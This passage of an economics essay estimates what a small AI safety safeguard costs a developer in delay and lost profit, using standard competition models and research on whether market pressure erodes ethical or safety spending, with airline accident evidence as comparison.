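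delay in years = ln(1 + extra compute needed) ÷ ln(yearly factor)

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated this factor at about six. It combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, then separated the gains due to better methods from those due to more training compute. With a factor of six, a developer that needs 5% more compute than it has must wait ln(1.05) ÷ ln(6) = 0.027 years, or about 10 days. An earlier estimate, cited in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), put the factor at about three, which gives 16 days.

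The factor is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates ranged from 1 to 50, depending on which family of models they used to work out the benefit of extra compute. At a factor of 50, the delay is less than five days. At a factor of 1, methods aren't improving, so waiting doesn't help.

The 10-day figure also holds only if the developer's compute stays constant. In practice developers keep adding chips, and Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models was rising almost twice as fast as it would have from better methods alone. At that pace, a 5% shortage of compute puts a developer only about five days behind a rival. The developer stays about five days behind for as long as the shortage lasts, rather than losing another five days every year.

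This holds only if the shortage doesn't slow the discovery of better methods. Ho and colleagues measured the compute used to train models, but a developer also uses research compute for experiments. If running fewer experiments leads to fewer discoveries, and the developer can't copy the missing ones from others, the gap will keep growing.

The 5% safeguard uses inference compute, so it delays research only if the developer takes the extra chips from research. Suppose 40% of a company's chips answer customers' requests and 60% do research. The safeguard needs 5% of that 40%, or 2% of all the chips. Taking them from research reduces its share from 60% to 58%, which at a factor of six is a delay of about seven days. If the company rents more chips instead, research isn't delayed, but the company either raises prices or earns less profit. Counting both the delay and the rental cost would count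 the same chips twice.

The cost of safety training includes the compute spent on testing. In the *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) experiments, evaluation took 45 to 71% of the GPU time for models with at least 3 billion parameters, and finding the failures to correct added to the cost. An estimate based on training compute alone could therefore miss more than half of the total.

### When a safeguard holds up a release

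The formula doesn't apply when a model is ready but has to wait for its safeguards. More compute may not speed up work on the safeguards, so the delay has to be estimated directly in days. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. The company instead launched on time and blocked almost all biology requests, so biologists had a worse product for about two months. An improved classifier then reduced the number of biology requests that went to a weaker model by about 85%.

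A weakness in a safeguard can also take a model off the market. The US government placed export controls on Fable 5 three days after its launch, having learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone and restored it 19 days later. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocked the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. A stronger safeguard at launch might have prevented the suspension, which lasted almost twice as long as the 10-day delay from losing 5% of research compute.

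## How much custom and profit a small disadvantage costs in theory

A company that charges 3% more than its competitors can lose 3% of its sales or all of them, depending on how alike the products are, how many companies sell them and how easily customers can switch. Economists' standard models of these situations all simplify, but comparing them is a good way to find out which facts about a real market matter most.

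Most of the examples below use the earlier batch of requests, which sells for $10 and needs $6 of compute. The 5% safeguard adds 30 cents to the batch's cost.

### Absorbing the cost or passing it on

If the company keeps its price at $10, its gross profit on each batch falls from $4.00 to $3.70, or by 7.5%. In general, if t is the percentage rise in direct cost and m is the gross margin,

fall in unit profit = t × (1 − m) ÷ m

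At a profit margin of m, direct cost is 1 − m of the price, so a safeguard that raises direct cost by a fraction t reduces unit profit from m to m − t × (1 − m). A 5% rise in direct cost takes 1.25% of unit profit at a margin of 80%, 7.5% at 40%, and 95% at 5%. Operating profit falls by a larger percentage, because research and overhead costs stay the same.

Suppose the company charges $10.30 instead. It still earns $4 on each batch but sells fewer of them:

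sales afterwards ÷ sales before = (1 + price rise)^(−own-price elasticity)

A 3% price rise reduces sales by about 3% if the elasticity is 1.1, by 14% if it is 5, and by 45% if it is 20. Gross profit falls by the same percentages, so this company earns more by passing on the whole cost than by absorbing it only if the elasticity is below about 2.6.

A company with a 40% margin is unlikely to have an elasticity of 20, though. If it did, a 1% price cut would take only 2.5% off its unit profit and raise its sales by about 22%, so it would keep cutting. The price that earns a company the most profit is the one at which

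gross margin = 1 ÷ own-price elasticity

A 40% margin therefore corresponds to an elasticity of 2.5, and a 5% margin to an elasticity of 20. The company with the 40% margin loses 7.5% of its gross profit if it absorbs the cost of the safeguard and 7.1% if it passes the cost on, so the choice hardly matters. The company with the 5% margin, which spends $9.50 on compute for each $10 batch, loses 95% of its gross profit if it absorbs the cost and about 60% if it passes it on.

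This rule gives a rough estimate of elasticity from the margin alone. It fails for a company that charges too little in order to grow, because its margin is thin even if its customers would accept a higher price.

### Identical products

In 1883 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand considered companies that sell identical products and compete on price. Suppose two of them each spend $6 to make a batch. The one with the higher price sells nothing, so they undercut each other until both charge $6 and earn no profit. If one company then adds the safeguard, its cost rises to $6.30, and its rival can charge $6.29 and take every customer. The company would also lose every customer if the safeguard added only 2 cents.

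If both companies have to use the safeguard, they both charge $6.30 and neither loses customers to the other. *Cost pass-through* (2014), RBB Economics' review for the UK's Office of Fair Trading, draws the same contrast for perfectly competitive markets. A firm can't pass on any of a cost that it alone bears, but if all firms bear the cost and their unit costs don't depend on output, customers pay all of it.

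Anyone who claims that every safety cost is fatal is in effect assuming Bertrand's market. Besides identical products, Bertrand's result requires a cheaper company that can serve every customer. If customers want 1,000 batches and the rival has enough chips for only 700, the other 300 have to come from the safer company, which can charge more than $6.30 for them. Customers must also be able to switch for free. If switching costs the equivalent of 50 cents a batch, they won't do it to save 30 cents. They must also know every price and be sure that the cheaper product is just as good, and a customer who would have to run tests to find out may not bother.

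Companies that host the same open-weight model come closest to meeting these conditions, though they can still differ in speed and reliability.

### When companies choose how much to sell

Bertrand was criticizing an older model by the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, in which companies choose how much to produce and the price settles at the level where customers buy all of it. Cournot's model fits better when companies must commit to capacity well before they sell it, for example by ordering chips.

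Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, applied a version of it to companies that use AI. With two companies, the first one's output is

q1 = (2 − g − 2c1 + g·c2) ÷ ((2 − g)(2 + g))

Here c1 and c2 are the companies' costs per unit, as fractions of the most anyone would pay for a unit. The number g measures how alike the products are, from 0 for unrelated products to nearly 1 for almost identical ones. Each company's profit is proportional to the square of its output, because a company that sells less also earns less on each unit.

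Suppose both companies' costs are 0.50 and the safeguard raises the first company's cost to 0.525. At g = 0.5, its output falls from 0.200 to 0.187, about 7%, and its profit falls by 13%. As g approaches 1, these falls approach 10% and 19%. Part of the loss occurs because the rival responds by producing more, which lowers the price. But the rival doesn't take the whole market, because selling that much would mean accepting a much lower price on everything it sells.

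The number of competitors matters more. Tsoy's formula for any number of companies gives these losses when only one of them has the 5% higher cost:

| Companies in the market | Products somewhat alike (g = 0.5) | Products nearly identical (g close to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Sales −7%, profit −13% | Sales −10%, profit −19% |
| 5 | Sales −12%, profit −22% | Sales −25%, profit −44% |
| 10 | Sales −20%, profit −36% | Sales −50%, profit −75% |
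| 20 | Sales −37%, profit −60% | Sales −100%, profit −100% |

The losses grow because extra competitors make margins thinner. When the products are nearly identical, the gross margin is about 25% with two companies, 8% with ten and less than 5% with twenty. With twenty companies, the safeguard costs more per unit than the company earned on each one, so the company stops selling. If all the companies adopt the safeguard, each loses 5% of its sales and about 10% of its profit, however many companies there are.

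The same sensitivity to cost can also encourage safety. In Tsoy's model, several companies buy access to one provider's AI model. The AI's mistakes, such as bad legal advice to a customer, can bring these companies fines or damage their reputations. A company that pays for extra safety training makes fewer mistakes, so its costs fall and it takes sales from its rivals. Tsoy found that competition generally leads these companies to spend more on safety than would be best for the industry's total profit. The provider may spend too little, because it receives only part of the benefit.

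Tsoy's result covers ordinary errors that hurt the company making them, not catastrophic risks. It applies to safety that recovers at least part of its cost, while Dafoe was worried about safety that doesn't recover any.

### When customers have different preferences

The economist Harold Hotelling imagined customers living along a street with a shop at each end. They prefer the nearer shop but will walk to the other one if it is cheap enough. For AI models, a customer's place on the street can stand for a preference, such as liking one model's style of writing. Let d be the dollar value of walking the whole street, which is the discount needed to attract a rival's most loyal customer. RBB Economics derives the results when the two companies have different costs. If k is the extra cost that one of them bears,

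market share = 1/2 − k ÷ 6d

profit afterwards ÷ profit before = (1 − k ÷ 3d)²

When costs are equal, each company charges its cost plus d, so a profit of $4 per batch means d is $4. The company with the safeguard raises its price by 20 cents. Its rival, under less pressure, raises its own price by 10 cents. The safer company's share falls from 50% to 48.75%, a loss of 2.5% of its sales, and its gross profit falls by 5%.

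For the thin-margin company, d is 50 cents and the safeguard adds 47.5 cents in cost. Its share falls to 34% and its gross profit falls by 53%. This is a heavy loss, but the company would lose all its customers only if the extra cost reached 3d, or $1.50. If both companies adopt the safeguard, both pass on the full cost and keep their profits, because everyone in this model continues to buy.

Lost quality has the same effect as extra cost. If the safeguard makes a batch worth v dollars less to customers, k + v replaces k in both formulas. The wrong refusals in the earlier example make a batch worth 50 cents less to customers, or 5% of the price. Adding the 30 cents of compute brings the disadvantage to 80 cents, so the company with a $4 profit on each batch loses 13% of its gross profit instead of 5%. Halving the refusals would help it almost as much as eliminating the compute cost.

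The street model has only two shops. In *Price and Variety in the Spokes Model*, Chen and Riordan extended the idea to many companies and found that prices stay above unit cost even with arbitrarily many companies. A small extra cost therefore need not be fatal in a crowded market, provided that customers still have real preferences between the products.

### Estimating losses from market shares

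Economists who study real markets often use logit demand, partly because they can fit it to data on prices and market shares. Each customer chooses whichever option is worth most to them after subtracting its price, and their tastes vary at random. With products of equal appeal, company i's share is

share = e^(a − b × its price) ÷ (1 + the sum of e^(a − b × price) over all companies)

where a is the products' appeal and b is how sensitive customers are to price. The 1 stands for people who buy nothing. The own-price elasticity is then

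b × price × (1 − share)

so a company with a larger share has a lower elasticity. If b × price is 12, the elasticity is 11.4 for a company with 5% of the market and 6 for one with half of it.

RBB Economics simulated a market of five identical companies under three common demand curves. Each company had a unit cost of 0.50, a price of 0.55 and an elasticity of 11. When one company's cost rose by 10%, it passed on 51% of the increase with straight-line demand, 89% with logit demand, and 96% with a curve in which customers swap one product for another at a constant elasticity.

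A 5% rise in the same equations gives the following losses:

| Demand curve | Sales lost by a company that bears the cost alone | Profit lost by that company | Profit lost by each company if all five bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 24% | 43% | 28% |
| Logit | 36% | 40% | 13% |
| Constant elasticity of substitution | 37% | 39% | 0% |

The choice of demand curve makes a large difference to prices and sales, but a company that bears the cost alone loses about 40% of its profit in every case. The simple formula for absorbing the cost gives a loss of 50% at these companies' 9% margin, which is a little too high because it leaves out price increases. So a good figure for gross margin is more useful than an exact demand curve when one company adopts a safeguard by itself, but the curve matters much more when a rule binds the whole industry. The zero in the last row comes from assuming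 that customers spend a fixed total on the five products whatever they cost.

### When customers agree which product is better

In Hotelling's model, customers disagree about which product they like best. Shaked and Sutton (1982), in *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation*, instead studied a market in which everyone would choose the better product if the prices were the same, but richer customers will pay more for it. Companies decide whether to enter the market, then choose their product's quality, then set their prices. Shaked and Sutton assume that production costs nothing, which keeps the mathematics simple.

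Two companies with the same quality are back in Bertrand's market and earn nothing. If their qualities are different but close, their revenues are

better product: ((2b − a) ÷ 3)² × (u2 − u1) ÷ u2

worse product: ((b − 2a) ÷ 3)² × (u2 − u1) ÷ u1

where u2 is the higher quality, u1 the lower one, and customers' incomes are spread evenly between a and b. Suppose the richest customer has three times the income of the poorest, and the worse product has 90% of the better one's quality. The better product then wins 83% of customers and earns more than 22 times as much revenue.

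If safety training lowers the quality of the leading company's product by 5%, the company stays in front but its revenue falls by 47%, because the smaller quality gap leads to fiercer price competition. A 15% loss of quality drops it to second place and cuts its revenue by 98%. For the company that was already second, a slight loss of quality would instead raise revenue, because the products would compete less directly.

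That holds only if the second company stays second. When the highest income is between two and four times the lowest, only two companies can sell anything. Competition between them pushes prices so low that even the poorest customers wouldn't take a third, worse product for free. A company that slips from second place to third therefore loses all its sales, however small the drop in quality.

The exact numbers shouldn't be applied to AI models, because customers often disagree about which model is best and a wider range of incomes leaves room for more companies. But the example illustrates why a company's rank can matter more than the size of the gap.

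Shaked and Sutton (1983), in *Natural Oligopolies*, showed that this limit on the number of companies applies if all customers would choose the best product when every product is priced at the cost of making one more unit. Only a limited number of companies can then charge more than that cost, however large the market grows. This tends to happen when better quality comes mainly from research or other fixed costs. If better quality makes each unit much more expensive to make, some customers will prefer a cheaper product, and any number of companies can survive.

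AI models have features of both cases. Training is a fixed cost, so quality that comes from better training favors a few leading companies. But when quality comes from using more compute on each answer, there is still room for cheaper models, because many customers won't pay for the extra quality on easy tasks.

A cost disadvantage can also turn into a quality disadvantage. In a second version of the Hotelling model, RBB Economics lets companies decide how much to spend on quality before they set prices. A company with higher unit costs expects fewer customers, so it has less reason to invest, while its rival has more. The loss of market share is multiplied by

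x ÷ (x − 2), where x = 9 × d × α

and α measures how expensive it is to improve quality. If x is 4, the loss doubles, so the company with the $4 profit on each batch would lose 5% of its sales instead of 2.5%. As x falls toward 2, the multiplier grows without limit. A small safety cost is therefore most dangerous where quality is cheap to improve and customers have little loyalty.

### When moving is costly

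A seller can charge existing customers more than a rival would, as long as the difference is less than the cost of switching. Sellers anticipate this, so they attract new customers with low prices and raise those prices later. Farrell and Klemperer (2006) call this "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing in *Coordination and Lock-In*.

Suppose two companies sell the same model, and each batch costs them $6 to supply. Each customer buys one batch a year for two years, and switching companies costs a customer the equivalent of $1. In the second year, a customer's current seller can charge $7, because the rival can't charge less than $6 without losing money and switching would add $1. Competition for new customers pushes the first-year price down to $5. Each customer therefore pays $12 over the two years, which equals the cost of serving them.

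One company now adds the safeguard, which raises its cost to $6.30. It keeps its existing customers at $7 but earns 70 cents from each instead of $1. To attract a new customer, it would have to match the rival's offer of $5 followed by $7. That would bring in $12 but cost $12.60, so the company stops winning new customers.

A company that adds the safeguard would therefore keep its existing customers but lose new ones to competitors. In a market that doubles in size every year, at least half of the customers are new, so the safer company's share would shrink quickly. If the products differed in ways that customers cared about, it would lose only some of the new customers.

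In the simplest models, such as this one, the early bargains cancel out the later high prices. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, explains that the two usually don't balance, because companies concentrate on their own customers instead of competing hard for their rivals'. In most models, switching costs therefore raise profits, which leaves more room to absorb a safety cost. Klemperer also noted little convincing evidence from real markets, although a few laboratory experiments suggested the same. Farrell and Klemperer add that switching costs can also lower average prices, depending on what customers expect to pay later.

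Many companies have to charge new and existing customers the same price. A company with many existing customers then tends to set a higher price, because it gains more from them than it would from attracting new ones. Klemperer calls this the "fat-cat" effect. It makes it easier for a large company to pass the cost of a safeguard on to customers, but the company's share gradually shrinks as smaller rivals win the new customers. The effect also helps a small company that uses a safeguard, because the company can charge less than a large rival even if its costs are higher.

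None of this protects a company whose customers already use several suppliers.

### Comparing the models

| Model | What makes a small cost decisive | What cushions it | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbing the cost | A margin so thin that the extra cost uses up most of the profit | A wide margin | Gross margin and compute's share of direct cost |
| Passing it on | A high own-price elasticity | Rivals that bear the same cost | Sales lost after a price rise that rivals didn't match |
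| Bertrand | Identical products and a rival able to serve everyone | Scarce capacity, switching costs, buyers who don't compare prices | Rivals' spare capacity and how many buyers compare offers |
| Cournot | Many companies selling nearly identical products | Few competitors, or products that differ | Number of competitors and how alike their products are |
| Hotelling | Extra cost plus lost quality approaching three times d | Strong preferences for one product | The discount needed to attract a rival's loyal customers |
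| Logit | Customers who are very sensitive to price | A large market share | Market shares before and after a price change |
| Shaked and Sutton | Losing a place in the ranking when only the best few can sell | A clear lead in quality, or customers who disagree about which product is best | The quality gap to the next company and how fast unit cost rises with quality |
| Switching costs | A market in which most customers are new | Many existing customers who would find it expensive to move | New customers' share of revenue, the cost of moving, and how many customers use several suppliers |

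## Whether thin margins make a firm drop safety

Depending on the market, the 5% safeguard can take about 1% of a company's gross profit or all of it. The company's leaders still have to decide whether to keep the safeguard, and some people will give up profit for something they care about. Economists disagree about whether tougher competition makes them less willing to do so.

### Safety as something owners pay for

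Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, argued that it does, at least in the short run. He treated ethical conduct as a normal good, meaning something people buy more of as their income rises. A company that saves money by behaving unethically can cut its price. Its competitors have to respond, so their owners earn less and become less willing to pay for ethics. Unethical conduct can therefore spread even if nobody becomes greedier.

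One of Shleifer's examples is child labor. A factory that hires children can undercut one that hires only adults. If the second factory has no profit to spare, it must hire children too or close. If it has some profit to spare, the owner can still refuse, but has less income to cover the cost.

Bribes that reduce a company's taxes spread in the same way. But a bribe for a permit the company was already entitled to raises its costs, so it doesn't help the company undercut anyone. The argument therefore covers only conduct that gives a company an advantage over its rivals.

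Shleifer expected moral pressure to work best on companies that earn extra profits. Protests can discourage Nike from using child labor because its brand earns it extra profit, whereas a subcontractor without a famous brand couldn't afford to give in. By the same reasoning, campaigners are more likely to influence a developer with a distinctive model than one of a dozen companies hosting the same open-weight model.

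He was more optimistic about the long run, because competition makes societies richer and richer societies pay more for ethical behavior. But he didn't estimate how fast an owner's willingness to pay falls as income falls, so his argument doesn't settle whether an owner would keep the 5% safeguard if, for example, profit halved.

### Why competition might make no difference

Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, also studied companies that care about both ethics and profit, but they found that under certain conditions the intensity of competition has no effect on how ethically a company behaves. They call this the irrelevance result.

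A safety measure might bother customers as much as a 10-cent rise in the price of a $10 batch. A company with an own-price elasticity of 2.5 would then lose about 2.5 of every 100 batches it sells. It was earning $4 on each, so it would lose about $10 in profit. A company with an elasticity of 20 would lose about 20 of every 100 batches, but it was earning only 50 cents on each, so it would also lose about $10. The losses are equal because a company that sets its most profitable price has a gross margin of 1 ÷ elasticity, so tougher competition reduces the profit on each batch in proportion to the increase in lost sales.

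Both companies then compare this $10 with the value they place on the harm the measure prevents over 100 batches. If they care equally about that harm, they make the same decision.

The general result needs a few symbols:

- x is how safe the company makes its product.
- W(x) is the product's effect on society per unit sold, in dollars. It rises as x rises.
- a is the weight the company gives to a dollar of that effect, compared with a dollar of its own profit.
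- c(x) is the cost of making one unit.
- f(x) is what the safety level costs the customer per unit, in dollars. It falls as x rises if customers like safety.
- p is the price, and P = p + f(x) is the net price, which is what customers respond to.
- D is the number of units the company sells, which depends on its own net price and its rivals'.

The company wants to maximize its profit plus the value it places on its effect on society:

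(p − c(x)) × D + a × W(x) × D

Since p = P − f(x), this is the same as

(P − f(x) − c(x) + a × W(x)) × D

Now suppose the company makes its product slightly safer and adjusts its price to keep P the same. Customers find the offer just as attractive as before, so D doesn't change. The company's gain is

(a·W'(x) − c'(x) − f'(x)) × D

where W', c' and f' are the changes in W, c and f for a small increase in x. At the company's preferred level of safety there is nothing left to gain, so this expression equals zero. Dividing by D leaves

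a·W'(x) = c'(x) + f'(x)

The left side is the value the company places on a little more safety, and the right side is what that safety costs the company and its customers. Demand has dropped out, along with the number of rivals, the elasticity and the margin. Dewatripont and Tirole showed that the result also holds when companies choose quantities instead of prices, when they collude, and when they care about the harm done by the whole industry rather than only their own share.

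The company must either keep the whole 5% safeguard or drop it, so it compares the safeguard's total benefit with its total cost. Suppose the safeguard prevents $2 of harm to outsiders per batch and costs 30 cents. A company that counts each dollar of that harm as 20 cents values the prevention at 40 cents and keeps the safeguard, while one that counts each dollar as 10 cents values it at 20 cents and drops the safeguard. If the safeguard also caused the wrong refusals from the earlier example, its total cost would be 80 cents and both companies would drop it.

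### What changes how much a company cares

Dewatripont and Tirole disagree with Shleifer because they assume that *a* stays constant, while in his account it falls as the owner gets poorer. If thinner profits reduced *a* from 0.2 to 0.1, the company in the example would drop the safeguard even though the safeguard's cost hadn't changed. Which assumption is better probably depends on who decides. A founder who lives off the company's profits may feel poorer when they shrink, but a manager on a fixed salary might not.

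The type of harm may matter too. *Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) found that markets with many small companies aren't vulnerable to misconduct if the ethical dilemma provokes an emotional response, or if companies react to new competitors by serving niches.

A manager's pay also affects the decision. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, a manager who receives a share s of the profit acts as if the weight on society were a ÷ s, so doubling the manager's share halves that weight. They cite a study that found private equity ownership of US nursing homes raised Medicare patients' short-term mortality by 10%. Private equity funds usually give managers strong financial incentives. The study is evidence about the pursuit of profit rather than competition, and it fits their view that governments should focus more on who controls companies than on how many there are.

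The preferences of employees and investors matter too. If staff accept lower pay to work for a company that uses the safeguard, saving it 10 cents a batch, the safeguard's net cost falls from 30 to 20 cents. The company that values a dollar to outsiders at 10 cents is then indifferent between keeping and dropping the safeguard.

### Which safety costs fit the model

The irrelevance result holds only if a company's concern about harm grows in proportion to its sales. This assumption is reasonable for a filter that stops individual customers from misusing a model, since twice as many requests mean roughly twice as much misuse. It is less reasonable for a test of whether a model might escape human control, because a single escape could be catastrophic however few customers the company had.

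Some people also object to an act itself, whatever its scale. Suppose the head of a company thinks that releasing an unfiltered model is wrong and would pay up to $1 million a year to avoid it. At 30 cents a batch, the safeguard costs $300,000 for a company that sells a million batches and $3 million for one that sells 10 million, so only the smaller company would keep it. Competition would therefore lead companies to behave more ethically if it divided the market among more of them, and less ethically if it left a few larger ones.

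The cost must also grow in proportion to sales. The 5% safeguard meets this condition, but safety training doesn't, because a company pays for it only once. Suppose the training costs $30 million and prevents harm that the company values at 40 cents a batch. If the company sells 100 million batches, the training is worth $40 million. If new rivals reduce its sales to 50 million, the training is worth only $20 million and the company skips it. Lower prices wouldn't have this effect if each company's sales stayed the same. In a fast-growing market, a company's sales can rise even as it loses market share, and higher sales make fixed safety costs easier to justify.

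A delayed launch fits the model worst, because the cost of waiting depends on what rivals do. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, studied two companies that can either launch a possibly unsafe AI system now or test it first. The first to launch wins a larger market share. In one version, testing reveals any danger and an early launch loses money on average. The companies would earn the most in total if both waited, but each may launch early to avoid coming second.

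If both systems have the same flaws and testing is unreliable, each company may instead wait for the other to launch and find out whether the technology is safe. Fewer companies then launch early than would maximize their combined profit. Choi and colleagues found that a race to launch was more likely when launching first brought a bigger advantage and when the two systems were more alike. They assume that a company can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm, which may not be true of the worst accidents.

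Finally, companies must be free to change their prices. A company that sells access through an API usually can, but a free chatbot can't attract users by cutting its price. Suppose a company must charge $10 a batch and earns $4 on each, whatever its rivals do. If competition doubles its elasticity from 2.5 to 5, a safety measure that costs customers 10 cents a batch now loses it $20 per 100 batches instead of $10, because its margin hasn't shrunk to offset the extra lost customers.

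Dewatripont and Tirole found that when prices are fixed, competition makes companies less ethical if customers prefer the unethical option, such as an easy opioid prescription, and more ethical if customers prefer the ethical one. A free chatbot that refuses too many harmless questions is therefore under more pressure to loosen its filter as competition grows. But if customers don't notice a safeguard, none leave because of it, so a fixed price makes no difference as long as the company can afford the extra compute.

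Dewatripont and Tirole cite two experiments that fit this distinction. In one, sellers set their own prices and chose between a clean product and a cheaper, polluting one. More competition didn't reduce their concern for the people affected by the pollution. In the other, eight people could each keep €10 or give it up to help save a mouse, which survived only if all eight gave up the money. People kept the money much more often than when one person decided alone. They had no price to adjust, and each could reasonably expect that someone else would keep the money and the mouse would die anyway.

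### Companies that have to break even

Dewatripont and Tirole's exception to their result is probably the most important one for AI developers. The result assumes that an ethical company can charge any price, even one that loses money.

Of the two companies in Bertrand's market, the one with the safeguard has a cost of $6.30 a batch and values the prevented harm at 40 cents a batch. Its rival cares only about profit and will sell for as little as $6. The safer company would like to charge $5.99, because it would lose 31 cents on each batch but prevent harm it values at 40 cents by taking a customer away from an unsafe product. If it has to break even, it must either charge at least $6.30 and sell nothing or drop the safeguard.

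Customers' preferences for particular products give the safer company more room. In Hotelling's street model, where d is the discount needed to attract a rival's most loyal customer, the company can charge the price it wants without a loss if

d ≥ (k + 2v) ÷ 3

Here k is the safeguard's extra cost and v is the value the company places on the harm prevented. If k is 30 cents and v is 40 cents, d must be at least 37 cents. A company whose rivals would have to offer a $4 discount is well above this minimum. A company that cares more about harm needs a larger d, because it wants to set a lower price to attract customers from its unsafe rival.

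Dewatripont and Tirole proved a more general result for markets where customers prefer the less ethical product. If every company must cover its unit cost, companies at break-even behave more ethically than the profitable ones until competition becomes intense. They then move toward the behavior of the least ethical company, in what Dewatripont and Tirole call a race to the ethical bottom. A single profit-seeking newcomer can start this race in a market of non-profits. The preferences of customers, employees and investors still influence every company, but the ethics of the more principled owners no longer matter.

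Hospitals provide some evidence of this. Dewatripont and Tirole cite research showing that when non-profit US hospitals faced more competition from for-profit ones, they gave financial results more weight in setting managers' pay and deciding whether to replace them. But these changes in how hospitals treated managers don't show that patients received worse care.

A company in this model breaks even once it has covered the cost of each unit, but an AI developer also has to pay for research and training. The wide-margin company from the first example has a 50% gross margin but keeps only $1 of every $10 after all its costs. It could be forced to choose between safety and survival long before its gross margin looked thin. But investors can cover losses for years if they expect profits later or care about safety themselves. So the irrelevance result applies to AI developers only if they are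 comfortably above break-even or have investors willing to cover the shortfall.

Ponthière and Stevens (2024), in *The Morality of Markets. A Critique*, argued that this exception makes the irrelevance result much less relevant to real economies. They also showed that a company can be forced to cut back on ethics even when customers prefer ethical products. In their example, one company cares about ethics and the other, which cares only about profit, always chooses an ethical level of 1 because customers will pay for that much. The table shows the level the ethical company chooses as customers' preferences for one company over the other, again measured by d, get weaker. The units are arbitrary.

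| Strength of customers' preferences (d) | Ethical company's level |
|---|---|
| 5.28 or more | 1.75 |
| 3 | 1.57 |
| 1 | 1.34 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 |

Competition has no effect when d is at least 5.28, as Dewatripont and Tirole predicted. Below that, the company gradually gives up its extra ethics. Its level of ethics approaches 1 but doesn't fall below it, because customers still reward that much. The ethics it gives up count as safety under Dafoe's definition.

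In symbols, the company now follows

a·W'(x) ÷ (1 + g) = c'(x) + f'(x)

where g measures how tightly the need to break even constrains it. For a company with a comfortable profit, g is zero. In the last row of the table it is 7.76, so the company behaves as if it cared only about a ninth as much as it does.

Ponthière and Stevens contrast this with the view of the economist William Baumol, who didn't want companies to set society's moral goals. He thought democratic governments should do that, and that a responsible company was one that didn't obstruct the resulting rules.

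### When customers can't tell which company is safer

The irrelevance result also assumes that customers know how ethical each company is. Baland and Ferroni (2026), in *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, considered what happens if they know only the average for the industry. The company's choice then satisfies

a·W'(x) = c'(x) + f'(average x) ÷ n

where n is the number of companies. Each company pays the full cost of its own safety but shares the customers' reward with all its rivals.

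Suppose customers would pay 20 cents more per batch for the 5% safeguard. If they can see which company uses it, that company has a net cost of 10 cents. If they see only the average of five companies, adding the safeguard earns the company 4 cents, so its net cost is 26 cents. As the number of companies grows, the net cost approaches the full 30 cents. Competition therefore reduces safety in this case, even if every company is profitable.

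The effect reverses if customers dislike a safety measure, because a company that drops it gets only part of the benefit. If customers don't care about the measure, the number of companies makes no difference. Investors with shares in several competitors could also reduce the problem, since they gain when one company improves the whole industry's reputation.

Customers notice when a model refuses a request, but much AI safety work is hard for them to see, such as how carefully a company tested its model for dangerous abilities. Baland and Ferroni mention labels, such as those for fair-trade products, as one way for customers to reward individual companies. Published results from independent tests could do the same for AI if customers read and trust them.

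Even customers who can see the difference may not pay for it. Ponthière and Stevens cite a German study in which many people said they cared about the welfare of farm animals but weren't willing to pay more for products that improved it. If customers act on only half their concern, the 20-cent reward becomes 10 cents. This lowers safety, but by the same amount whether competition is weak or strong.

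Tsoy's model of companies that buy access to an AI model gives more encouraging results for errors that hurt the company making them. Suppose that doubling safety data halves accidents, and that the provider does little safety training itself. With two companies selling somewhat similar products, Tsoy's formulas imply that each would choose about 15% more safety data than would maximize the industry's total profit. With five, each would choose about 53% more. But each of the five would still choose about 17% less safety data than each of the two, because it sells less and so gains less from preventing accidents.

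The provider's own safety training helps all these companies. Together they might be willing to pay for more of it, but the provider negotiates with each one separately. It invests more when it charges a flat subscription than when it charges per token, because per-token charges make customers use the AI model less. The economic model leaves out catastrophes. Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside these negotiations, so the provider would have even less reason to invest.

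### Evidence from airlines, factories and banks

Airlines are a useful comparison because accidents are rare, serious and hard to hide. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's operating margin in one year with its accidents the next, controlling for flight length, the airline's experience, its share of international flights, the greater danger of flying in Alaska, and changes that affected all airlines.

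Rose found that an operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher went with 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 rather than 3.42 per million departures for an average airline in the 1980s. This result could be due to chance, but the effect was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with itself over time. That makes it less likely that the link exists only because good managers are better at both making money and preventing accidents.

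Rose found that the link between margins and accidents was strongest for smaller airlines, where each extra percentage point of margin went with 2 to 3% fewer accidents. She found no clear effect for the largest airlines, and suggested that they may have found it easier to raise money or that regulators may have watched them more closely.

She also studied the incidents (dangerous events that didn't end in an accident) that 26 airlines reported from 1981 to 1986. Small airlines had 4 to 8% fewer incidents for each additional percentage point of margin, but large airlines had more. These figures are less reliable because airlines differ in how readily they report incidents.

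The wide-margin company in the earlier example lost 2.5 points of operating margin to the safeguard. If Rose's average figure applied to it, that loss would be associated with about 2.4% more accidents. There is no particular reason to expect the same figure for AI, but it illustrates how gradual the effect was for airlines. Less profitable airlines became somewhat less safe but didn't abandon safety. One reason may be that federal rules set a minimum level of safety for airlines, while a voluntary AI safeguard has no such minimum.

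Rose also found no increase in accident risk after the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, so her results don't show that competition itself made flying more dangerous.

Later research found a more complicated link between profit and safety. BYU researcher Madsen studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and, according to the university, found that they were safest when their profits were much better or much worse than in the recent past. Every 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal went with a 7% lower chance of an accident. Madsen doubted that managers deliberately cut safety to reach a financial target, but the pattern suggests that a company that narrowly missed its target may be more tempted to save on safety than one that fell far short.

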